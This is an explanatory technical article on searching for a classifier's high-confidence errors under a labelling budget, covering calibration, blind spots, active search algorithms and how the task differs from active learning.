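# Finding a classifier's high-confidence errors with a limited number of labels

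## What is a high-confidence error, and why does the classifier not reveal it?

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers today are machine-learning models trained on labelled examples. Along with the label, a classifier usually returns a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the probability that the label is right. A high-confidence error is a wrong label whose score is above a threshold the user chooses. These errors are harmful because people tend to act on high scores without checking them. Finding them requires checking labels by hand, and there is usually only enough money for a few checks.

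*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained to tell cats from dogs using photos that show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour alone perfectly separates the two classes in these photos, so the model can learn to use colour and ignore other evidence, such as nose shape and whiskers. When it is then given a photo of a white dog, it labels the dog a cat with high confidence.

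The white dog is a false positive for "cat" because the classifier wrongly gave it that label. If false positives for "cat" do the most harm, the user makes "cat" the critical class and searches only among the inputs with that label. Somebody has to look at the photo to learn that the animal is a dog. The literature calls this source of true labels the oracle. It is usually a person, and each question to it takes time or money. The classifier may also be a black box, which means the user can see its labels and scores but not its workings or training data. In that case, the user can't look through the training photos and notice that they include no white dogs.

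The confidence score does not reveal the error because the model computes it from the same learned rule as the label. Under the colour rule, whiteness is strong evidence that an animal is a cat, so a white animal that is not a cat gets both the wrong label and a high score.

### Known and unknown unknowns

The model might call a grey dog a cat with a score of only 0.55, because grey lies between the colours of the two training classes. This is a low-confidence error, or known unknown, which a user can find by checking predictions with low scores. The literature calls a high-confidence error, such as the white dog, an unknown unknown.

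Both terms were in use in American defence procurement by the late 1960s, and Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made them famous at a press briefing in February 2002. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost applied them to classifiers in *Beat the Machine* (2011). *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) uses the plainer name "high-confidence errors" and credits a later version of *Beat the Machine* with the idea of searching for them.

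Attenberg and colleagues consider a firm that filters web pages for hate speech so that advertisements do not appear beside it. When the filter passes a hateful page as harmless, usually nobody finds out, whereas a credit-card customer eventually complains about a fraud that was missed. Hate speech is also rare, under 0.1% of pages by their figure. Suppose it is 0.1% and the filter is right on 95% of each class (the paper prints "95% error rate", but the arithmetic only works for 95% accuracy). A reviewer who reads pages at random then needs to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the filter missed, and about 1,000 of those will be harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

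Ordinary quality control makes this worse. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, using the example of a photo that may or may not show a cat. A person checks the photo if the model's score is low, but nobody checks it if the score is high, so no one sees the white dog.

### What a calibrated score promises

One might hope that a better confidence score would solve the problem. The relevant standard is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for every value p,

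$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

If a classifier is calibrated, 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are right. This definition is based only on the score of the winning label. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also gives a stricter definition, which requires the probabilities for all the other labels to be calibrated too, but uses the weaker one because it is more practical.

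Even a calibrated classifier makes confident errors. Of 1,000 predictions it makes with 0.95 confidence, about 50 are wrong, and if the errors are independent, any count from roughly 36 to 64 would be unremarkable. Most experiments in this field set the threshold at 0.65, a confidence at which a calibrated classifier gets 35 of every 100 predictions wrong. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that errors at this rate may show only that the model performs as expected. They prefer to search for overconfidence, the amount by which confidence exceeds the actual rate of correct predictions.

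Calibration is also a property of the whole set of predictions, so a calibrated model can still be wrong on every example of one kind. Suppose the 1,000 predictions at 0.95 are all "cat", but 40 of the photos show white dogs. If the model makes 10 mistakes among the other 960, it has 50 errors in total, which is exactly the 5% that calibration requires, yet it is wrong on every white dog. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which every answer gets the same score, equal to the overall accuracy. The calibration error is then zero, but the scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

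### Scattered errors and blind spots

The 40 white dogs form a blind spot, a group of similar inputs on which the classifier is confidently wrong. Finding one misclassified white dog is a strong reason to check the other white animals. The 50 errors could instead have been scattered, with one photo blurred, another showing the animal from behind and a third wrongly labeled in the user's own records. Finding one such error would hardly help to find the next. A search with few checks can beat random sampling only if the errors follow some pattern, as the white dogs do.

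How often real errors cluster this way is an empirical question. Lakkaraju and colleagues explicitly assume that errors caused by biased training data are concentrated in particular regions of the data rather than scattered at random. They cite Attenberg's group, who found that the errors paid participants had found in two web-page filters were regular enough for a second model to learn. That result is encouraging, but people looking for errors probably follow themes, which would make the errors they find look more regular than those in a random sample of inputs.

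Blind spots have several causes. The white dog error comes from biased training data, which leave out a kind of input that turns up later. In other cases, the training data suit one purpose and the classifier is then used for another. Lakkaraju and colleagues created this kind of mismatch deliberately by training models on Amazon reviews of electronics and testing them on reviews of books. The word "predictable" is praise for a battery but usually a complaint about a novel, so a model trained on electronics reviews could misclassify a book review that uses it. Blind spots can also arise when time passes, when the classifier is used in a new place, or when the meaning of the labels changes slightly.

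High-confidence errors sometimes come from how the model fits its data. Maurer and Bennette mention models that are too simple to express the real pattern. A very flexible model can instead overfit, learning coincidental details of its training examples. For example, if most of the cats in those examples were sitting on the same carpet, the model may later give a high "cat" score to anything on that carpet.

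The last cause is missing features. If the model received only the average colour of each photo, no number of training photos would teach it to tell a white dog from a white cat. A user who still has the full photos can group the white dogs by their noses and find more of them. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that no method will do better than blind search when the user's data also lack the distinguishing feature.

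### Who faces the problem

The most ordinary case is a company that buys predictions from a ready-made classifier, such as those sold by Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services. These classifiers need no training data from the customer, but Maurer and Bennette observe that a customer with few labelled examples cannot properly evaluate them. Bansal and Weld, in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, name medical diagnosis and the prediction of reoffending as the settings where high-confidence errors matter most. Courts may use predictions of reoffending, and Lakkaraju and colleagues give COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool for sentencing, as an example of a model whose users see neither its details nor its training data.

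High-confidence errors can do harm because safeguards often cover only low-confidence predictions. A clinic might send a scan to a second radiologist only if the model's confidence is below 0.8. A scan that shows a tumour but is classified as healthy with confidence 0.97 would then not get a second review.

### How well calibrated are current models?

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts N predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps by bin size:

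$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy are ten points apart on average, in either direction.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reported that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, and later work mostly found them overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image classifiers are underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photos. ConvNeXt, one of the newer designs, reached 86.2% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer reached 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. For anyone worried about confident errors, underconfidence is safer than overconfidence.

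That result holds for familiar images, and blind spots mostly lie elsewhere. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images or switched to harder collections, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the newer ones ended up close to calibrated or slightly overconfident. Correcting the confidence scores after training did not carry over well to these images either. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by one fitted constant, cut ConvNeXt's ECE on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016. But on the two heaviest levels of corruption, it raised the ECE of EVA, another newer network, by 0.018 and 0.034. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result for a satellite-image model, whose ECE on cloudy images went from 0.400 to 0.403 after a correction fitted on clear images. The user fits the correction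 on the labelled data at hand, which may contain no examples from the blind spot, such as white dogs.

Many people now use large language models as classifiers by describing the labels in a prompt, but the models' developers publish little about calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey.

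*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and saying "25%" earns 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, which the paper emphasizes, but both scored 0.103 to three decimals, so that comparison is weak evidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 is much better evidence that a capable recent model can be badly overconfident.

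*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) contains the measurement closest to the white-dog problem. The study tested 19 language models on 18 text-labelling tasks, with 7,977 items in all, and used three of the tasks as a pilot. None of the services returned usable internal probabilities, so each model wrote a confidence from 0 to 100 with its answer. The study also covers Jev, a commercial "decision model" from September 2026 that returns a probability for every label and no text. The figures below are medians across the other 15 tasks.

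| Model | ECE | Share of items at 0.9 or above | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.307 | 85% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

A calibrated model would be right on at least 90% of the items in the last column, but only three of the 19 language models reached that level. The OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have worsened their results, since ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that GPT-5 was better calibrated at higher settings. Some of the "errors" will also be disagreements over the correct label, because Ibrahim and Zaki treat one official label per item as correct on questions where trained annotators disagree.

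Disputed labels hardly explain the worst case, though. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 0.9. Its accuracy on those items was 38.3%, against 37.1% on the whole task, so the confidence score carried almost no information about which answers were correct. The 19 language models also did poorly. On macro-F1, a measure that counts all classes equally, nine of them scored higher than Jev's 26.9 out of 100, but even the best, at 31.4, fell below the random baseline of 33.3. The labels are learnable, since an older and much smaller model trained on the task's own labels reached 71.6 in 2023. The annotators probably used "empathy" in a different sense from the models, which would make this a blind spot caused by a shift in the definition of the task.

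Jev's calibration on one task could not be inferred from its results on others. Before running their study, Ibrahim and Zaki predicted that its calibration would suffer on a task about Indian English dialect, but this was its best-calibrated task, with an ECE of 0.063. They advise labeling a small set by hand for each new task before trusting any threshold.

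## How is the search posed as a sequence of label requests under a budget?

Lakkaraju and colleagues turned the search for high-confidence errors into an optimisation problem, and Bansal and Weld later kept most of their set-up. Given a classifier M and a critical class c, the user collects every input that M labelled c with a confidence score above a threshold τ. These N inputs form the pool, and the user keeps their scores. An oracle, o, gives the true label o(x) of any input x the user asks about. Each request is a query, and the budget, B, is the maximum number of queries the user can make.

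In the cat-and-dog example, c is "cat" and the pool might be the photos the model classified as cats with a score above 0.65. A black cat that the model classified as a dog is not in this pool, so a user who also wants to find mistakes of that kind has to run another search with "dog" as the critical class.

### What is a query worth?

Lakkaraju and colleagues give the t-th query, x(t), the utility

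$$u(x(t)) = \mathbb{1}[o(x(t)) \neq c] - \gamma \cdot \text{cost}(x(t)).$$

The first term is 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The cost is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the time or money the oracle needed. The user chooses γ, also between 0 and 1, which sets how heavily cost counts against finding errors. The goal is to choose B inputs from the pool, one after another, to maximize their total utility.

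In the experiments, τ was 0.65, γ was 0.2 and B was 20% of the pool. The labeling cost was 1 for every photo, so finding an error was worth 0.8 and checking a correct prediction was worth −0.2. For text, the cost rose with length, from 0 for the shortest item to 1 for the longest.

A uniform cost has no effect on which inputs are best. If every query costs k and the user finds E errors, the total utility is

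$$\sum_{t=1}^{B} u(x(t)) = E - \gamma k B,$$

and the last term is the same whichever inputs the user picks. With 100 photos, 12 errors give a total of −8 and 15 errors give −5. Both totals are negative, but the search with more errors still wins, so one can ignore the cost and count errors.

Unequal costs can change which review is the better query. A long review with a 0.30 chance of being misclassified and a cost of 1 has an expected utility of 0.10. A short one with a 0.25 chance and a cost of 0.1 has an expected utility of 0.23, so it is the better query if nothing else depends on the answer. The formulation treats the cost as unknown until the oracle has answered, although a user could count the words in a review beforehand.

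The cost would also matter if the user could stop early. At a cost of 1 and γ = 0.2, a final query would then be worth making only if the chance of an error were above 0.2. But the formulation requires exactly B queries. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest, as a possible extension, limiting the total cost instead of the number of queries.

Bansal and Weld leave out the cost and attach the utility to the whole set of queried inputs. If Q is that set and $y_Q$ its true labels, the problem is to find

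$$Q^{*} = \arg\max_{Q \subset \text{pool},\ |Q| \le B} U(Q, y_Q).$$

(The paper prints |Q| < B but defines B as the largest number of queries allowed.) One possible U is the number of errors in Q, which is the 2017 conference version's utility without the cost. U can also count an error for less if the user has already found a similar one. Bansal and Weld propose a coverage-based utility of this kind.

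The user has to pick inputs without knowing their labels. If the user knew them, the counting version would be trivial, since any B errors would be a perfect answer. Both papers let the user see each label before making the next query, so the user chooses a policy, a rule that picks the next input based on the labels seen so far. One can compare policies by their expected utility over the inputs' possible labels.

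### Why does the order matter?

Suppose a classifier has labelled all six photos in a pool "cat", and the user can check three. Five of the photos come from one pet-adoption listing and show the same white animal, so their labels are either all right or all wrong. The classifier gave each of these five a score of 0.75. The sixth photo shows an unrelated grey animal and has a score of 0.70. If the scores are calibrated, the white animal is a dog with probability 0.25 and the grey animal is a dog with probability 0.30.

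A user who must choose all three photos in advance does best with the grey one and two from the listing, which gives 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.80 expected errors. Three photos from the listing would give only 0.75.

Suppose the user now sees each answer before choosing the next photo. One obvious rule is to always check the photo most likely to be an error. Under this rule, the user starts with the grey animal, whose label reveals nothing about the listing, and uses the two remaining queries on the listing. If the first of these shows a cat, the last query cannot find an error. This rule also finds 0.80 errors on average, as does most-uncertain search, the baseline that checks the pool in order of increasing confidence.

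It is better to start with the listing. If the first photo shows a dog, the user checks two more from the same listing and finds three errors. If it shows a cat, the user leaves the listing and tries the grey animal. The expected number of errors is

$$0.25 \times 3 + 0.75 \times 0.30 = 0.975.$$

| Policy | Errors if the listing shows a dog | Errors if it shows a cat | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
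| Best fixed list | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Always the likeliest error | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Listing first, leave after a miss | 3 | 0.3 | 0.975 |

The whole gain comes from the case in which the listing shows a dog. In that case, a user who started with the grey photo has used a query on a 0.30 chance of success while the listing still had photos that were certain to be errors. All three policies have the same 52.5% chance of finding no errors.

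The gain is 0.175 for any budget from two to five queries. With one query, the grey photo is the best choice. With six, the user checks everything, so the order doesn't matter.

### What does the search have to assume?

Starting with the listing helped because one label determined four others. Something similar can happen in a real pool if, as Lakkaraju and colleagues assume, errors clump together and the features available to the user distinguish the clumps.

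A search policy can beat random choice only if the errors clump. Suppose a pool of 1,000 inputs contains 50 errors, and every arrangement of those errors is equally likely. However many labels the user has seen, all the unchecked inputs have the same chance of being an error, so it doesn't matter which one the user checks next. With a budget of 200 labels, every policy finds 10 errors on average.

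Clumps don't help a user who can't see them. Suppose the six photos arrive as shuffled file numbers, with no pictures or scores. Five of the labels are still either all correct or all wrong, but the user doesn't know which five, so every unchecked file is equally likely to be an error. The six files contain 1.55 errors on average, so any policy that checks three of them finds 0.775 on average.

For this case, Lakkaraju and colleagues cite Wolpert and Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem, which states roughly that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. They conclude that no learning algorithm would then beat blind search, which is a little too strong if the confidence scores carry any information. If scattered errors are more common at low scores, a user can beat random choice by checking the low scores first, even without clumps.

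Clumps make it useful to choose each photo based on earlier answers. If the five white animals had been unrelated, each with its own 0.25 chance of being a dog, no answer would have changed the odds on any other photo. No policy would then have beaten the best fixed list, with its 0.80 expected errors.

The experiments by Lakkaraju and colleagues provide little evidence of how often errors clump in practice. In three of their four data sets, they removed whole subgroups from the training data, which made clumps very likely. In the fourth, they used a model trained on Amazon reviews of electronics to classify reviews of books, and did not control the pattern of errors.

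### Active search

The same problem appears in other fields. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) studies active search, which looks for members of a rare class, called targets, by labelling items one at a time. Its examples include fraud detection and drug discovery. The utility is the number of targets found. If the targets are the pool's high-confidence errors and all queries cost the same, this is the problem of Lakkaraju and colleagues.

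The theory needs a probability p(x | D) that input x is a target, given the set D of inputs labelled so far. The deployed classifier can't provide it, because its score for a photo stays the same however many white dogs the user has found. The user needs another model that learns from the oracle's answers. Garnett and colleagues used a simple one based on the k most similar inputs, or nearest neighbours:

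$$p(x \mid D) = \frac{0.1 + \text{number of labelled neighbours that are targets}}{1 + \text{number of labelled neighbours}}.$$

An input with no labelled neighbours has a probability of 0.1 of being a target. If it has one labelled neighbour, the probability is 0.55 when that neighbour is a target and 0.05 when it is not. The formula only makes sense under both assumptions, that targets lie near each other and that the user's features put similar inputs close together.

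Given such a model, the Bayesian optimal policy is the one with the highest expected number of targets at the end of the search. Write $V_\ell(D)$ for the number of further targets the user can expect with ℓ queries left and the best possible choices. Then $V_0(D) = 0$, and

$$V_\ell(D) = \max_{x}\Big\{\, p(x \mid D)\,\big[1 + V_{\ell-1}(D \cup \{(x,1)\})\big] + \big(1 - p(x \mid D)\big)\,V_{\ell-1}(D \cup \{(x,0)\}) \Big\},$$

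where (x,1) records that x turned out to be a target and (x,0) that it did not. The user works out the expression in braces for every unlabelled input and queries the one with the largest value. This value includes both the chance of an immediate find and the worth of the answer for later queries.

With one query left, the rule picks the item most likely to be a target. With three left in the pet example, a listing photo has the value 0.25 × (1 + 2) + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.975. The grey photo has the value 0.30 + 0.50 = 0.80, since two queries on the listing add 0.50 whatever the grey animal turns out to be. The rule therefore picks the listing photo, although it is less likely to be a target. Garnett and colleagues make the same point with three items, two of which share a label. If the pair are targets with probability ε and the single item with probability δ > ε, then with two queries, starting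 with the pair finds ε(1 − δ) more targets on average than starting with the single item. With the probabilities from the pet example, this is 0.175, which is also the difference between 0.975 and 0.80.

### How much does planning cost?

Each further step of the recursion tries every remaining input with both possible labels, so planning ℓ queries ahead among n inputs takes time on the order of $(2n)^\ell$. For a pool of 1,000 inputs and a budget of 200 labels, that is about $10^{660}$ operations. When Garnett and colleagues timed the choice of a single query in a collection of 38,079 computer-science papers, planning two queries ahead took 166 seconds. They estimated that planning three ahead would take 146 days and planning four ahead would take 30,500 years.

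They also found a way to discard inputs that cannot be the best choice, which cut these times to 0.2 seconds, 15 seconds and about 12 minutes. It works only for models in which finding a non-target never makes another input more likely to be a target, such as their nearest-neighbour model.

A practical shortcut is to choose each query as if only a few were left. Garnett and colleagues tested this on a collection of papers in which the targets were the 2,198 that had appeared at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. They started from one known NIPS paper and made 500 queries. Always choosing the likeliest paper found 167 targets on average, planning two queries ahead found 180, and planning three ahead found 187. Random choice would have found about 29. Most of the improvement over random choice therefore came from learning from the answers, and planning three queries ahead found 12% more targets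 than always choosing the likeliest paper.

A short horizon can do much worse than that. Garnett and colleagues proved that for any two horizons and any factor, there is a problem where the longer horizon does better by that factor. This is because a user who plans ℓ queries ahead can't tell a group of ℓ targets from a larger one. Suppose the pool contains many large groups, each with a 0.25 probability of being all errors, and many unrelated inputs, each with a 0.30 probability of being an error. With 100 queries, a user who always picks the likeliest error queries only the unrelated inputs and expects 30 errors. A user who tries one group after another has three misses on average before the first hit, then stays with that group and expects about 97 errors.

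Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017) proved in *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search* that no policy that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimal policy's expected finds. The proof assumes that the policy can only query the model for one input's probability of being a target at a time, given some set of labels. It constructs problems in which a small hidden set of inputs encodes the location of a large group of targets. A policy has almost no chance of finding those targets without first finding the hidden set, which a polynomial-time search is extremely unlikely to do.

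Changing the utility does not necessarily avoid the difficulty, since *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) proves the same result for a broad range of utilities that reward variety. But these are worst cases, and there is no reason to expect some of the labels to encode where a classifier's errors are. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every problem, though a fast method may still work well on ordinary ones.

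### Methods that work in practice

Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid the recursion by sorting the pool into groups and choosing among them with a bandit algorithm, a standard method for dividing tries between options of unknown value. Jiang and colleagues instead simplify the recursion. Their method, efficient nonmyopic search (ENS), pretends that the user will make all the queries after the next one at the same time. The best choice for such a batch is simply the inputs with the highest probabilities, so the value of querying x becomes

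$$p(x \mid D) + \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\text{sum of the } \ell - 1 \text{ largest } p(x' \mid D \cup \{(x,y)\})\Big],$$

where y is the still unknown label of x and the sum runs over the other unlabelled inputs. In the pet example this gives exactly the right values, 0.975 for a listing photo and 0.80 for the grey one. Because ℓ is the number of queries really left, the method explores more when the budget is large and takes the likeliest target at the end.

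With 500 queries on a slightly larger collection of papers, ENS found 22% more targets than a method that plans two queries ahead. It was behind most other methods for about the first 80 queries because it was still exploring. Its advantage was much smaller in a test on 120 drug-discovery problems. With one way of describing the molecules, ENS found 303 active compounds on average, compared with 297 for planning two queries ahead and 289 for always choosing the compound most likely to be active.

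Nguyen, Sarkar and Garnett (2024), in *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning*, trained a small neural network to copy the choices of ENS, making it possible to search much larger collections. On 6.7 million molecules, the network took about 37 minutes per query, compared with an estimated 10 hours for ENS. The table gives the average number of targets found with 100 queries.

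| Task | Items | Always the likeliest | ENS | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease hotspots | 1,500 | 48.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
| Clothing images | under 70,000 | 51.7 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| Alloys that form metallic glass | 106,810 | 88.8 | 91.1 | 89.9 |
| Active drug compounds | about 100,000 | 80.7 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
| High-scoring drug-like molecules | over 1.5 million | 11.2 | not run | 15.5 |
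| Active drug compounds, larger pool | 6.7 million | 36.9 | not run | 39.8 |

Planning helped a great deal with the clothing images but hardly at all with the alloys, where nearly nine out of ten queries succeeded without it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the likeliest-first rule's failures to its tendency to get stuck in small regions of targets. None of these tasks involved a classifier's errors, so we can only guess how much planning would help find them. Each run also started with one known target, whereas a user who has just begun to check a classifier may not know of any errors.

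Sending queries to the oracle in batches, as one might do with a team of annotators, can also reduce the number of errors found. In the pet example, a user who submits all three photos at once gets the same 0.80 errors as with the fixed list. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, proved that for a budget of T queries, there are problems where the best one-at-a-time policy finds at least on the order of b/log T times as many targets as the best policy with batches of b.

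### Guarantees for problems with more structure

Researchers have recently looked for conditions under which a fast method has a guarantee. Ghuge, Moondra and Singh (2026), in *Stochastic Function Certification with Correlations*, study the reverse problem of finding k targets with as few queries as possible. They cite a 2019 result that, when the labels can be related in any way, no efficient policy can guarantee an approximation factor that grows more slowly than $n^{0.16}$.

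The guarantee is much better when the relations come from hidden causes that are independent of each other. Each input depends on a few of these causes and is a target if at least one of them is active. With two causes per input, the method needs at most on the order of log k times as many queries as the best policy. With up to ρ causes per input, the factor grows to ρ² log k. For n hidden causes with two per input, a policy that fixes the order of its queries in advance can require on the order of √n/log n times as many queries as one that adapts to the answers.

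This is a natural description of blind spots, since "the model fails on white dogs" could be one hidden cause and "the model fails on blurred photos" another. But the method requires the user to know in advance which causes affect which inputs and how likely each cause is to be active, and someone checking a black box knows neither.

The method in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) needs less information. It aims to find a single target at the lowest total cost, using a score that is easy to obtain for each candidate and a check that takes more resources. The paper applies it to finding a correct answer among many generated by a language model. If a higher score never makes a candidate less likely to be a target, the method's expected cost is at most 154 times the optimum, even though the user starts without knowing how scores relate to success. The paper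 also proves that some assumption of this kind is necessary.

The factor of 154 is a worst-case bound. On the coding problems for which the model had produced at least one correct answer, the method was 5.5 times as efficient as the most efficient fixed policy that also solved them all. On mathematics problems, it was 2.9 times as efficient.

Using this result to search for classifier errors would require ranking the pool from low confidence to high and assuming that errors never become more common as confidence rises. Blind spots can easily break that assumption. If the white dogs all score near 0.95 and most predictions near 0.70 are right, the ranking puts the white dogs last.

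## How does this differ from active learning?

Active learning also uses a limited number of queries one at a time, but its purpose is to train a better classifier. The user trains a first version on a few labelled examples, and a query rule then picks an unlabelled input. The oracle labels it, the user retrains the classifier with the extra example, and the cycle repeats until no queries remain. In his lecture slides *Active Learning*, Mohri says the objective is to need fewer labels than passive learning, which trains on a fully labelled random sample.

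### Three query rules

Uncertainty sampling picks the input on which the classifier is least sure. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, called it "by far the most popular" strategy. With two classes, it picks the input with the smallest margin, which is the gap between the two class probabilities. It therefore selects an input with a confidence of 0.51 (a margin of 0.02) long before one with a confidence of 0.97 (a margin of 0.94), which it may never select.

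Query by committee trains several classifiers on the same labelled examples and picks the input on which their votes are most divided. With a committee of five, it picks an input that splits the vote three to two before one on which all five agree.

Expected error reduction estimates what each label would do for the classifier. For every unlabelled input x and every label y it could have, the method retrains the classifier with that example added and estimates the errors that would remain on the unlabelled inputs x′. It then picks

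$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x) \sum_{x'} \Big[1 - \max_{y'} p_{+(x,y)}(y' \mid x')\Big],$$

where p is the present classifier and $p_{+(x,y)}$ the retrained one. With 1,000 inputs and two classes, a direct calculation takes 2,000 retrainings for a single query.

### Four differences

In active learning, the classifier is retrained as new labels come in, so an error found in one round may be gone by the next. A user searching for high-confidence errors doesn't change the classifier, often because it belongs to someone else. The labels can still update a separate model of where the errors are, as in active search.

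In active learning, a label is valuable if it improves the classifier's predictions on other inputs, so even a label that confirms a prediction can be valuable. Such a label has no value to a user who counts errors.

The two methods also query different inputs. Uncertainty sampling considers every unlabelled input and mostly queries those near the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to the other. The search for high-confidence errors only queries inputs in its high-confidence pool, which lie away from that boundary.

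Finally, the usual test of active learning is the classifier's accuracy on separate labelled data, while the test of a search is the errors it finds. Suppose a user sorts 1,000 photos from lightest to darkest. The first 600 show cats and the rest show dogs, except that photos 201 to 210 show white dogs. A learner that assumes a single cut-off between cats and dogs can find it by repeatedly halving the range. It checks photo 500, gets the label "cat", and so never checks a lighter photo. After ten labels, it has found the cut-off and classifies 99% of the photos correctly, which is an excellent result for active learning. But none of those labels reveals any of the finished classifier's errors, which are the ten white dogs.

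To be sure of finding the white dogs, somebody would have to check every tenth photo among the first 600, which could take 60 queries. After the first white dog turns up, at most eight more queries would show where the group begins and ends.

The next table uses the earlier example of the classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs by colour, with "cat" as the critical class and a threshold of 0.65. The orders are for the case where nobody retrains the classifier between queries.

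| Photo | Classifier's label and score | Order in uncertainty sampling | Order in most-uncertain search | Value when counting errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey cat | cat, 0.51 | 1 | not in the pool | – |
| Brown dog | cat, 0.68 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Black cat | dog, 0.93 | 3 | not in the pool | – |
| White dog | cat, 0.96 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog in a cat costume | cat, 0.97 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| White cat | cat, 0.98 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

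Labelling the grey cat would help place the boundary between the two colours, but the photo is outside the pool. Retraining on the photo of the dog in a costume would do little for accuracy because hardly any other photo resembles it, but it counts as a full find in the search.

Labelling the white dog would be useful for both purposes. If there are many white dogs, one label could weaken the colour rule. Uncertainty sampling still ranks it fourth, because the ranking depends only on the score. Expected error reduction accounts for what the label would change, but it weights the informative answer, "dog", by the current classifier's probability for it, which is only 0.04.

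Bansal and Weld concede that active learning is probably the better choice for a user who wants to improve a classifier. Their method is for a user who wants to understand the limitations of a classifier that someone else supplied. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest combining the two tasks by retraining the model on the errors a search finds, which is possible only if the user has access to the model.

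### Can active learning find confident errors?

Lakkaraju and colleagues write that active learning "cannot be used for discovering unknown unknowns", and they give two reasons. First, active learning takes place during training, but the classifier in their problem is already deployed. Second, the query rules rely on information from the model, which has no useful information about its own blind spots.

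Uncertainty sampling over all inputs usually misses high-confidence errors. If thousands of photos have scores near 0.5, the budget will run out long before the white dog at 0.96 is labelled. Uncertainty sampling may still find such errors if the classifier is being retrained. Labels on grey animals might make it rely less on colour and more on nose shape. The white dogs would then lose their high "cat" scores, and the classifier would either get them right or become unsure enough for them to be queried. This can't happen with a fixed classifier.

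A committee of classifiers has a better chance of finding these errors. Colour and nose shape both separate the training photos perfectly, so one member could learn to use colour and another nose shape. They would then disagree about the white dog, however confident each was. But classifiers trained in the same way on the same photos may well all learn the colour rule, and then they would all give the white dog the same wrong label.

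The claim is false if the user applies uncertainty sampling only to the pool. This is the most-uncertain search, a baseline that Lakkaraju and colleagues describe as similar to uncertainty sampling. Its first picks lie just above the threshold. With a calibrated classifier and a threshold of 0.65, about 35% of these picks are high-confidence errors. In Bansal and Weld's experiments, the baseline beat the bandit method of Lakkaraju and colleagues on a utility that rewards variety. However, it is bad at reaching the errors with the highest scores. A user who can check a fifth of the pool won't reach the dog in the cat costume if more than a fifth of the pool has lower scores.

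Some active learning methods depend little on the classifier's scores. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* distinguishes methods that narrow down the set of candidate classifiers as quickly as possible from methods that exploit natural clusters in the unlabelled data. A cluster-based method that labels a few inputs from every cluster will find the white dogs if they form their own cluster, even if the classifier gives them all a score of 0.96. Attenberg and Provost describe a hybrid method by Donmez and colleagues that first explores the data using a rule that accounts for how densely the inputs lie. Once progress slows, it switches to uncertainty sampling to fine-tune the boundary.

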